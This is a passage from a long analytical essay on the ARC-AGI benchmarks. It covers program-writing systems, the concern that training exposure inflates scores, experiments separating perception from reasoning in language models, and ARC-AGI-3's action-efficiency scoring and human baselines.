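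Berman's improvement can't be credited to English alone, because he also moved to a newer model, xAI's Grok-4. A better comparison is with Eric Pang's system, which kept Python and built up a library of useful programs as it went, much as DreamCoder did. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. On a set of 120 puzzles, Berman's lead would be about four. The two systems also differ in other ways, but these scores don't suggest that one language is much better than the other.

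Giving a model a Python interpreter can make a much bigger difference. The reported ARC-AGI-2 score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rises from 6.11% to 26.38% when the model can run code as it reasons, with no change to its weights.

It is tempting to attribute this to a better rule language, but the model could already write Python without the interpreter. What it gained was the ability to run the code, which helps in at least three ways:

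- It can test a rule on the examples instead of imagining the result.
- It can measure the grid, for example by having the computer count the cells of a shape or find its holes.
- It can produce the answer by running a program, which avoids copying mistakes in a large grid.

Only the first of these is mainly about finding the rule. The second makes up for trouble reading text grids, and the third for trouble writing them. A useful experiment would give the model only one kind of help at a time, such as a tool that measures objects but can't run a proposed rule. Without that experiment, the rise from 6% to 26% is consistent with both sides of the argument about representation.

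Having a model write Python is not enough by itself to score well. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer's system SOAR trains a language model on its own attempts to write and correct programs, and reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes how two people spent about three months on Python program writing for ARC-AGI-2, including an extension of SOAR. They scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two puzzles out of 120. Poetiq's software also had models write Python, and scored 54%. The systems used very different models and computing budgets, and those differences evidently mattered far more than the choice of Python.

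This changes the problem that icecuber and ARGA had with missing operations. Python can express practically any ARC rule, but blind search would never find a twenty-line program. A language model finds it because training has made some programs much more likely than others. "Move until contact" no longer needs to be in a list of operations if the model was trained on thousands of loops that stop at an obstacle. In Chollet's terms, the prior knowledge has moved from the rule language into the model that proposes the rules, where it is much harder to measure.

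### Knowledge-dependent overfitting

ARC Prize thinks this stored knowledge has weakened ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as tests. Overfitting normally means that a model has learned its training examples too closely and fails on new ones. Secret test puzzles guard well against this because memorised answers don't help solve them.

Recent models face a different criticism. ARC Prize argues that reasoning models can now reliably handle tasks in any field that their training covers well and where something can check their answers. These models can adapt to tasks they haven't seen, but only within some distance of what their training covers. Enough training on material like the public puzzles can bring the hidden ones within that distance.

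ARC-AGI-2's designers matched its evaluation sets on human accuracy so that scores would be comparable across them, and ARC Prize describes the puzzles as independent draws from the same distribution. This is good practice for most tests, but it is a problem for a test of novelty because it makes studying the public puzzles the best preparation for the hidden ones. Matching human accuracy doesn't by itself make the rules similar, but people with the same puzzle-writing habits designed both the public and hidden sets.

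The main evidence is still that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names for bare digits without being told them. ARC's pairing of 6 with magenta is arbitrary, so the model almost certainly learned it from ARC material and recognised the test from the format alone.

However, recognising the format is very different from knowing the rules. ARC's public puzzles and the software for displaying them have been online since 2019, along with much discussion, so any model trained on a large part of the internet would probably pick up the colour code. The incident is good evidence of exposure to ARC, but very little evidence of how much that exposure raised the score.

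Chollet and colleagues also say that human reasoning is not limited by knowledge in the same way. This seems too strong. An adult who solves the puzzle with the key has probably used keys on maps and charts for years, which is learned knowledge rather than core knowledge. People in Johnson and colleagues' study also described ARC objects as flowers and vessels. People may well need less relevant experience than models do, but these puzzles don't show that they need none.

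### Are the hidden puzzles still new?

A defender of the high scores can reply that the private puzzles are new to the models, whatever they have trained on. Nobody has published these puzzles, and the contest systems run offline. The designers also treated one of two puzzles as redundant when they judged that a single program would probably solve both, so each puzzle should need its own solution. If the private set still has 120 puzzles, a score of 91.25% means finding the right rule for about 109 of them, from a few examples each.

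This is a good reply to the claim that the models have merely memorised answers, and it has some force against the charge of overfitting. The stated purpose of ARC-AGI-2 was to test whether a system can combine known rules and concepts in novel ways. A model that learned about keys, holes and recolouring from other puzzles and then combined them correctly has done that. It would be unfair to reclassify this ability from intelligence to overfitting because the score rose from 3% to 91%.

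But the reply shows only that the models generalise. The scores still do not measure how much knowledge and experience a system needed to do so.

ARC Prize introduced the cost per puzzle partly to deal with this. At launch it argued that unlimited brute force could eventually solve ARC, so a score means little unless we know what it took to get. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* calls accuracy figures without costs "marketing, not science". Reporting costs does help expose heavy search, such as Poetiq's at $31 per puzzle.

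Costs are a poor measure of learning, though, because they exclude training. Practising on millions of similar puzzles, which Chollet's formula penalises, can even lower the measured cost, because the model may then need fewer tokens for each new puzzle. Costs also depend on chips and on what companies decide to charge.

The human figure has similar problems. ARC Prize reports $17 per puzzle for people, which mostly reflects what it had to pay them to attend, and thinks the real limit is between $2 and $5. NVARC cost 20 cents per puzzle, much less than a person by either figure, but this doesn't show that it learned more efficiently.

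In late 2025 ARC Prize predicted that engineering would be enough to raise accuracy to the 85% target, but that improving efficiency would need new scientific ideas. The prediction about accuracy looks right, since four teams had passed the target a year later, although Chen's method may also contain new ideas. The prediction about efficiency is harder to judge because nobody has measured efficiency in the relevant sense.

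CompressARC's 4% is still the closest thing to a low-experience score on ARC-AGI-2. Its network is tiny, so a better design might score much higher with the same few examples. So far, the scores above 80% come from systems that have had a great deal of other training, or whose training is unknown.

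## 2025 to 2026: Experiments that separate perception from reasoning

A model that gets an ARC puzzle wrong may have misread the grids, or read them correctly and failed to find the rule, and the score is the same either way. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to distinguish these two kinds of failure, mostly by giving models the same puzzles in different forms.

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that vision-language models do worse than people on ARC-like puzzles mainly because of perception. They define perception as recognising the objects in a picture, and reasoning as finding the pattern that connects those objects across the examples.

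### Describing each image first

Their experiment has two stages:

1. **Perception.** A model gets one image at a time and describes it in words.
2. **Reasoning.** A model gets the whole puzzle, with the descriptions beside the images, and gives an answer.

In the puzzle of the bar and the wall, the first description might be "a red vertical bar near the left and a grey line down the right edge". The describing model is given only that one grid, so its description can't reflect the fact that the bar will move. ARGA's object lists for GPT-4 lacked this safeguard, because the program chose a definition of an object to suit each puzzle.

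Wang and colleagues didn't use ARC itself. They used three related collections:

- **Mini-ARC** has smaller grids, fewer colours and simpler rules than ARC.
- **Bongard-LOGO** shows two groups of drawings, only one of which shares some concept, and asks which group a new drawing belongs to.
- **ACRE** shows which sets of objects activate a board. The solver has to predict whether a new set will activate it, or recognise that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

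They tested GPT-4o on Mini-ARC and Bongard-LOGO, and LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker open model, on ACRE:

| Collection | Images only | With the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | 22.0% | 34.5% |

All three gains are 11 to 13 points, but guessing would score 50% on Bongard-LOGO. If each ACRE question counts separately, guessing among its three answers would score about 33%, so LLaVA's gain only brings it up to chance.

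A second ACRE test supports their claim better. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA did the reasoning, the score rose to 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone. Better descriptions therefore closed about 85% of the gap between the two models.

### What the models got wrong

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and assigned each failure to a cause. They attribute about 80% of failures to perception. These are their counts, with errors on the examples and on the test image added together:

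| | Correct | Perception error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images only | 6 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, with descriptions | 13 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, images only | 62 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | 73 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, images only | 12 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, LLaVA's descriptions | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 41 | 0 | 9 |

Wang and colleagues attribute each failure to its earliest mistake, so the 80% counted as perception errors may include cases where the model misread the grid and would also have missed the rule. Better perception alone wouldn't fix those cases.

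On Mini-ARC, the descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but correct answers rose by only seven, and reasoning errors rose by eight. With the descriptions, GPT-4o read 26 puzzles without a perception error and solved 13 of them. Without them, it read 11 correctly and solved six. At that rate, it would solve only about half of Mini-ARC even if it never misread a grid. Perception was the more common obstacle, but GPT-4o often failed at reasoning even when it read a puzzle correctly.

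### Do the descriptions only help perception?

Wang and colleagues credit the whole improvement to better perception, arguing that a description of one image contains nothing about how the images are related. Describing each image in isolation is a good safeguard, but it doesn't rule out two other explanations.

Naming objects already does some of the abstraction, as it did in the object lists for GPT-4. The prompts also tell the model to attend to features that people notice, such as objects and their shapes. This can also mislead the solver. In the puzzle where a red bar rises towards a ceiling in three separate columns, the description "a red horizontal bar" would suggest the wrong rule.

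ACRE is an extreme case because only a short process of elimination remains once someone has listed the objects in each picture and whether the board was active. An ARC solver also has to construct a whole output grid.

The other explanation is that a model that describes every image writes much more before answering, and extra writing often helps by itself. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version in which the model wrote the same amount about something other than the objects.

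The result is also hard to apply to ARC scores, because ARC Prize sends its puzzles as text, and trouble with images can't explain a low score on a text-only test. Wang and colleagues say they study vision-language models because most leading models take these tests in that form, but a model that accepts images doesn't necessarily receive any.

### The same puzzles as text and as images

Beger and colleagues compared text and images directly on ConceptARC, a collection of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Its designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people. The models had one attempt, at a medium reasoning setting, with or without the ability to run Python:

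| | Text | Text and Python | Images | Images and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who saw images, scored 73%. All three models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the pattern in their scores is more informative than the absolute scores.

The models often got the grid size wrong when they worked from an image. With Python, they could measure the image using image-processing software, which helped o3 a lot. Without Python, more reasoning didn't help o3 with images. It scored 6.7% at the low reasoning setting and 5.6% at the medium one.

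The image condition is also harder than the task people did, because people drew their answers in colour, while the models had to translate colours into rows of digits. Some of the models' errors came from that translation.

The output format affected the text scores too. Claude often put brackets or other separators in its grids, which the official scoring rejects. Accepting these answers would raise its text score from 60.2% to 72.5%.

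Even when working in text, o3 had trouble with large answers. It scored 80% on the "Count" puzzles, where the output is often a single row or column, while people scored 61%. On the "CleanUp" puzzles, where the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of the grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state their rules, and sorted these by hand. They labeled a rule "intended" if it used the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind, and "unintended" if it fit all the examples for some other reason.

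In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule instead sorted the least frequent values and returned the second smallest, which produced the correct grid. In another puzzle, about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This also happened to work, although that measure is unrelated to being at the bottom.

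About 27% of o3's correct grids in text came with an unintended rule or one that didn't even fit the examples. For people the figure was about 7%. The following counts for o3 with Python come from converting the published percentages into numbers of puzzles:

| o3's rule | Text: puzzles | Text: correct grids | Images: puzzles | Images: correct grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 264 | 192 | 98 |
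| Unintended, fits the examples | 137 | 76 | 89 | 27 |
| Doesn't fit the examples | 65 | 23 | 171 | 15 |
| Unclear or missing | 3 | 0 | 28 | 0 |

In text, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles but found the intended rule in 57%. With images, it solved 29% and found the intended rule in 40%. Accuracy therefore overstates how often o3 grasped the concept in text and understates it with images. The gap between text and images was 46 points in accuracy but 17 points in how often o3 found the intended rule.

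With text, o3 produced the correct grid 96% of the time when it had the intended rule and 55% of the time when it had an unintended one. Unintended rules are less reliable on a new grid, even within the same puzzle. With images, o3 produced the correct grid only about half the time when it had the intended rule, so many of its failures with images came after it had understood the puzzle.

The comparison with people is uncertain despite the gap between 27% and 7%, because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify 19% of the human rules for correct grids and had no human rules for incorrect ones. People gave both a correct grid and the intended rule in 54% to 68% of attempts, depending on what the unclassified rules were. o3 did so in 55% of attempts with text input, so people may be well ahead of it or about level.

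One can also object that an unintended rule isn't a mistake, because it fits everything the solver was shown. On this view the shortcuts come from the format, since digits have an order that colours lack. The o3 data give some support to this view. Of the rules o3 found that fit the examples, about a third were unintended when the puzzles were given as text, compared with 16% when they were given as images without Python. With Python, the share for images rose to about a third, perhaps because the software turns the picture back into numbers. But o3 found fitting rules for far fewer puzzles from images without Python, and those may be the puzzles whose intended rule is easiest to see.

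### Finding a rule and carrying it out

If models can often get the idea from a picture but can't draw the answer, it makes sense to use pictures only for the idea. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* tests this on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The model first states the rule, and then applies it in a separate step. Each step can use either text or images:

| | Text, no separate rule | Rule from text, applied in text | Rule from images, applied in text | Rule from images, applied to images |
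|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.25% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0% | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.25% | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

The second and third columns differ only in how the model saw the examples when it looked for the rule. Showing them as images raised the score by 3 to 3.5 points (12 to 14 puzzles), a small gain that appeared in all three models. Applying the same rules to images lowered the score by 7 to 20 points, so it is this second step that makes scores lower with images alone.

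This fits Beger and colleagues' finding that o3 often had the right rule for an image and still got the grid wrong. However, the two studies disagree about the first step, since o3 found the intended rule more often from text than from images in Beger and colleagues' data. The studies used different puzzles and models, but another likely reason for the disagreement is that the second step in *Think Visually, Reason Textually* includes the examples as text. A model can then correct details it misjudged in the picture, so a roughly right rule may be good enough.

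The full method adds a check in which the program draws the model's answer as a picture and the model judges whether it follows the same pattern as the examples. If not, the model tries again in text, up to three times. The full method raised GPT-4o from 8.25% to 14.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 35% to 42.25%, and o4-mini from 42.25% to 46.75%.

After three rounds of checking answers, o4-mini had gained 1 point with text checks and 2.5 points with picture checks. The paper suggests that a model tends to confirm its own mistakes when it checks its work in the same format it used to solve the task.

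### Filled squares and typed symbols

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, tested how well models read images of simple grids when there is no rule to find. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to copy out 15 grids without using tools. Each grid had 15 by 15 cells, and each cell was either filled or empty.

Levental drew each grid as two images. One showed typed symbols, with "#" for a filled cell and a full stop for an empty one, and the other showed black and white squares. Both were images, so the models had to use vision for each.

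| | Typed symbols | Filled squares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT | 84.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini | 62.8% | 28.7% |

The scores are F1, which combines the share of filled cells that a model found with the share of its marked cells that were actually filled. They are very low for squares. About 60 of the 225 cells in an average grid were filled, so a model that left every grid blank would have got 73% of the cells right. With squares, Claude got 67% right, ChatGPT 66% and Gemini 73%.

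Levental suggests that the models locate things precisely when they can read them as text, and only roughly otherwise. In a smaller test on three grids, writing a 0 or 1 inside each square raised Claude's score to 80% and Gemini's to 86%. ChatGPT scored 51%, less than it did with typed symbols.

The experiment tested each condition once, through the companies' websites, using grids that weren't ARC puzzles. F1 also penalizes small shifts heavily, since a copy that is off by one column can lose most of its score. Even so, the gap in all three models is large enough that showing a model a picture is a poor way to give it the information a person would get from the same image.

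### Nine ways to write a grid

While building a solver for ARC-AGI-2, Land compared nine text formats for the grids, including spaces, semicolons, Python lists, XML tags and lists of coordinates. CSV, with commas between cells and one line per row, worked best. Poor formats lowered performance by roughly 10%. Land gives no scores for the individual formats, so the ranking's reliability is hard to judge.

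Coordinate lists were among the worst formats, although Wu and colleagues had found that coordinates helped GPT-4o with movement puzzles. Land attributes this to the difficulty models have writing such compact formats. A format that makes movement easy to calculate can still make it hard to write out a full grid as the answer.

Beger and colleagues tried a simpler change on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "&" for 2 and "%" for 5, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. They ran each version twice:

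| Public evaluation set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

They interpret the drop as a sign that training on ARC has fitted the model to the usual digits. This is plausible, and would mean that the standard scores overstate how well GPT-5.2 handles unfamiliar puzzles. But the punctuation itself could also have caused some of the drop, since rows of punctuation marks are unusual input and the tokeniser may merge neighbouring symbols. Either way, GPT-5.2 solved about two thirds of ARC-AGI-1 with the grids written in symbols it had probably never seen used for ARC, which is hard to explain by memorisation of the grids.

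Different formats also help with different puzzles. Land's solver, which scored 72.9% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, tried 130 public test grids through text, images and code. It solved six only through images, seven only through code and two only through text. With 8 to 11 attempts per format, luck could explain some of these results. Luck is a poor explanation for one puzzle about magnifying a small region, which the solver got right in seven of ten attempts with images, one of eight with text and none of eleven with code.

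Land deliberately used slightly distorted images. Exact drawings did worse in early tests, and Land suspects they made the models more likely to go back to reading cell by cell.

### Objects and relations inside the models

All of these experiments infer what a model perceived from what it wrote. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) instead examined the network's internals in *Matching Object or Relation?*, using a task from developmental psychology.

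The model receives two sample pictures that share a made-up name. Each shows a row of three shapes, for instance small, large, small. The model then has to choose which of two new pictures the name also applies to. One has new shapes in the same pattern, and the other has the original shapes but breaks the pattern. Young children tend to choose the picture with the original shapes, while adults tend to choose the one with the same pattern.

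Stronger models also choose the pattern. GPT-5.4 chose it every time and GPT-5.4-mini 32% of the time. When Minegishi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to reason step by step first, it chose the pattern 83% of the time.

In open models that tended to choose the pattern, the early layers of processing represented pictures as similar when they contained the same objects, and later layers did so when they shared a pattern. A few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, largely determined the choice. Switching off three of them in one Gemma 4 model reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance, but the model was still right every time when it reasoned step by step.

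Minegishi and colleagues then showed two Gemma 4 models ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles as images. Switching off the three "relation" heads lowered the share of correct cells more than switching off three random heads did. They counted cells because too few whole grids were correct to show a difference. The comparison would be more convincing if the control heads had been equally important for some other task, since most heads do very little.

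The result most relevant to the argument about perception may come from adding random variation to the colours and sizes of the shapes. One of the smaller models then chose the pattern about 50% of the time, down from about 75%. Some of the colours became ambiguous at the strongest setting, so part of the drop may be ordinary misrecognition. But the result means that a worse view of the objects can make a model look as if it can't grasp relations, and someone reading its answers could easily mistake this for a reasoning error.

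Perception and reasoning also don't divide neatly into stages. The network represents a relation between objects before it produces any text. This goes beyond recognising what is in the picture, but it is hardly reasoning in the sense of working through steps. Wang and colleagues would count it as reasoning, though a psychologist might reasonably call it perception.

### Chollet's reply

Chollet rejected the perception argument in a 2024 interview, before most of these experiments. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had asked several times whether models that accept images would do better. According to the forum post *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, Chollet said that fine-tuning language models on ARC shows they can parse the inputs, so parsing isn't the problem.

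The later evidence on images favours Chollet, since the models in these studies did much worse when given only pictures. His point about parsing also agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could read the digits in the kind of puzzle it usually failed.

But fine-tuning results are weak evidence about models that haven't been fine-tuned. Training on thousands of grids may teach a model to read them, in which case the original model did have a reading problem. A model may also be able to parse each cell without seeing how the cells fit together. Rotating a puzzle leaves its digits just as easy to parse, yet GPT-4 failed nearly all of the vertical versions that Xu and colleagues gave it as text.

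### Nobody has given people the digits

Many people who make the perception argument say, as a thought experiment, that a person who had to solve ARC from lists of numbers would do terribly too, so the test is unfair to machines. Wang and colleagues print one puzzle both as a picture and as nested lists of digits, and state without testing it that the lists are far harder for people.

Beger and colleagues suggest that people given digits might also use the order of the numbers as a shortcut, and say that nobody has tested this. For now, the argument that people would score lower with digits rests on intuition. It is probably right, at least for large grids, but nobody knows whether scores would fall by ten points or sixty.

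The result would depend heavily on how the digits are laid out and whether people may use pencil and paper. Digits printed in rows still form a grid, so a person could see a column of 2s at a glance. A single long line would better imitate what a language model receives, but people with pencil and paper would probably start by drawing the grid from it.

Even if people scored much lower with digits than with pictures, the usual comparison, which gives people pictures and models digits, would not be unfair to models. In Beger and colleagues' tests, o3 scored 77% with digits and 6% with images, so digits suit it better, just as pictures presumably suit people. Testing people with digits would still be useful, because it would separate the puzzles that the format makes hard for everyone from those that only models fail.

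## March to June 2026: ARC-AGI-3 and the scoring of action efficiency

A static ARC puzzle contains all the evidence the solver gets, so the solver never has to decide what to find out. Chollet listed this among ARC's weaknesses in 2019. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the reasons for the change. To do well in an unfamiliar game, a player has to explore, remember what happened and choose intermediate goals, as well as work out rules. A game also records every move, so testers can measure how much experience a player needed to succeed. ARC Prize presents this measure as a practical version of Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills.

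The new design also responds to the worry that AI companies had trained on puzzles very similar to the hidden ones. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2.

### What the agent receives

At each turn, the agent (the person or AI system playing) receives a frame, a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, or sometimes a series of frames that form an animation. It then takes one action, which can be pressing one of five keys, pressing undo or selecting a cell by its coordinates. Each game allows only some of these actions. Nothing moves between turns, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

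The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain what the actions do or what counts as winning. The games' public names are codes such as "ls20" because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that people and AI systems received identical information. The content was the same, but people played on a coloured screen, while language models got a text version of each frame, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes. A full frame has 4,096 cells, compared with 35 in the puzzle of the bar and the wall, and the agent gets a new frame after every move.

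### The first moves of ls20

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, shows how one run of the public game ls20 began. The opening frame contains these objects:

- an orange and blue square, five cells wide, on a floor of tiles of the same size;
- a white and grey plus sign, six steps from the square;
- a black box with a small blue shape inside;
- a copy of that blue shape in the status display, twice as large and turned a different way;
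- a yellow bar and three small red squares, also in the status display.

The four arrow keys are the only legal actions. Banwait's agent pressed "up", and 52 cells changed. The square moved up one tile, which changed 50 cells, and the yellow bar lost two. The agent could conclude from this one key press that it controlled the square and that the bar was probably counting down its remaining moves.

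The rest takes more exploration. Stepping on the plus sign changes the large blue shape far away on the screen. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes this shape as a key and the box as an exit door. The player has to change the key until it fits the door, then go to the door. In the 2025 version of the game, the second level added pellets that restored the player's supply of moves, the third made the key's colour matter, and the last showed only part of the map.

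The first level of every game is an easy tutorial. Random key presses have a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20. The designers capped this chance at 1 in 10,000 for later levels.

### Why count the actions?

The 2025 preview showed why counting completed levels wasn't enough. Rudakov and colleagues built a program that plays without learning any rules. It records every frame and the actions it has tried in each. If the current frame has an untried action, the program takes it. Otherwise it follows the shortest known route to a frame that has one. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six preview games, given eight hours and tens of thousands of moves per game.

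In the preview contest, Rudakov and colleagues' program completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions. A rival system called Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed five levels in 11,890 actions. ARC Prize scored entries by their efficiency compared with people, so Fluxonian scored higher despite completing fewer levels, with 8.04% to the program's 3.64%.

### The formula

ARC Prize calls the score for the full benchmark Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, let *h* be the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* the number the agent took. The levels are numbered from 1, and an unfinished level scores zero.

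```
Level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h / a)²

Game score  = sum of (level number × level score)
              / sum of all level numbers

Total score = average of the game scores
```

A game's score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the early ones.

(The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%, and so does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, so the version above puts the cap after the squaring.)

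Here is an invented game with three levels:

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | Not finished | 0% | 3 | 0 |

The agent used twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2, so its efficiency there is one half and its level score is a quarter. Its game score is (1 + 0.5)/6, or 25%. Even if it had used fewer actions than people on both completed levels, it could not have scored more than 3/6, or 50%.

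ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks half credit would be too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what it learned earlier.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes or run code without lowering its score. Restarting a level after losing also counts as an action, and the agent can't go back to improve its result on a finished level, as *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) explains.

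To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since an agent that slow would earn at most 4% for the level anyway. But levels have to be played in order, so an agent that is stopped early cannot play the later ones. Suppose an agent needs six times the baseline number of actions to complete level 1 of the invented game, and then matches people on levels 2 and 3. It would score 84% without the limit and zero with it. There may be few such agents, but it is plausible that a system would explore a lot at first and then play well.

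### The April revision

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result, and the maximum level score was 100%. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median result and raised the maximum to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). With an even number of players, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle results.

One reason was luck. On at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest route, and because one of the fastest players had set the baseline, that choice could lower the score sharply. The other reason was that a player could easily beat the baseline on almost every level and still score under 100% because of one poor level.

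The new baseline can greatly change the score for a level. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the median person took 15, an agent that took 20 would score 56% instead of 25%. But ARC Prize reports that overall scores rose by only about half a percentage point.

### What the score leaves out of Chollet's formula

Of the quantities in Chollet's 2019 formula, RHAE measures only experience, and only the experience a system gets inside the game.

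Actions are a rough measure even of that. Chollet's experience term counts relevant new information, whereas RHAE gives the same weight to a move that reveals a rule and a move that crosses the floor. Suppose a level takes at least 40 moves for someone who already knows the rules. A person uses 10 more to explore, for a total of 50, and an agent uses 30 more, for a total of 70. The agent scores 51%, although it explored three times as much. If the level took only five moves plus the same exploration, the totals would be 15 and 35, and the agent would score 18%. The score therefore depends less on learning in levels that require more walking.

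ARC Prize does collect data that could separate the two. For each game, it estimates the fewest actions needed by a player who already understands the rules, and compares this with the best first attempts. The difference is roughly the number of actions those players took to learn the rules, but the official score doesn't use it.

RHAE doesn't account for prior knowledge, so, like the cost per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, it can make a heavily trained model look like an efficient learner. To limit this advantage, ARC Prize relies on the differences between the public and hidden games, and on testing models that nobody has specially prepared.

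*ARC-AGI-3* describes action efficiency as covering data, time, computation and risk in a single number. It covers data and risk fairly well, since every move reveals something and could end the game, but it doesn't cover time or computation. An agent that has worked out the rules could try a million sequences of moves in simulation, play the shortest, and score better than one that thought briefly and took a slightly longer route.

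*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that comparing actions can reveal differences that accuracy does not, but warns against defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency. Two players can take the same number of moves for different reasons, and one may have been lucky.

### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and nobody told them the study was related to AI. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

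About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans score 100%, but as with ARC-AGI-2, this means only that somebody solved each game.

Typical players did much worse. In the published results for the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten players who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 12 finished sp80. ARC Prize describes the public games as the easier ones, so the completion rate could well be lower for the hidden games.

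The baseline for a level includes only people who completed that level. Of the 14 people who played a game called g50t, three reached the end, so the baseline for the last level is the median of those three results. ARC Prize also excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games without trying, and didn't count attempts of 30 actions or fewer.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", because the designers choose games that some people can solve and then compare the AI only with those who succeeded. This is too harsh on the choice of games. If the aim is to find things that people can learn and machines can't, the designers have to start with games that people can learn, and ARC Prize is open about doing so. The objection to the baseline is stronger. A score of 100% means matching the typical successful player on each level, and on the hardest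 levels that is a small and probably rather able group.

OpenAI later used ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate what the average tester would have scored on the public games, and got 48%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the human standard was lower than it looked, but the figure is plausible because most attempts ended before the last level, and even people who finished a game were often slower than the baseline. A fair comparison with an ordinary person would therefore use about 48%, at least on the public games. Nobody has published such an estimate for the hidden games, which ARC Prize uses for its official scores of AI models.

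### Scores below 1%

At launch, none of the leading models came close to either human figure. The scores from launch day are in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and *ARC-AGI-3* lists slightly different ones in its version of 20 April:

| Model | Launch day | 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
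| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The April revision can't explain all of these changes. It could only raise the score of a given run, yet GPT-5.4's score went down, so the two columns probably come from different runs or settings. The order of the models means little at this score level.

Scores this low are also hard to interpret, because the formula can give weak players with different abilities nearly the same score. In a game with six levels, the first level carries 1/21 of the weight. A model that completed the first level of every such game with three times the human actions, and nothing else, would score about 0.5%. A model that matched people on the first level of one game in ten and failed everywhere else would score about the same, even though it had learned almost nothing about most of the games and the first model had learned something about all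 of them.

### Three kinds of error

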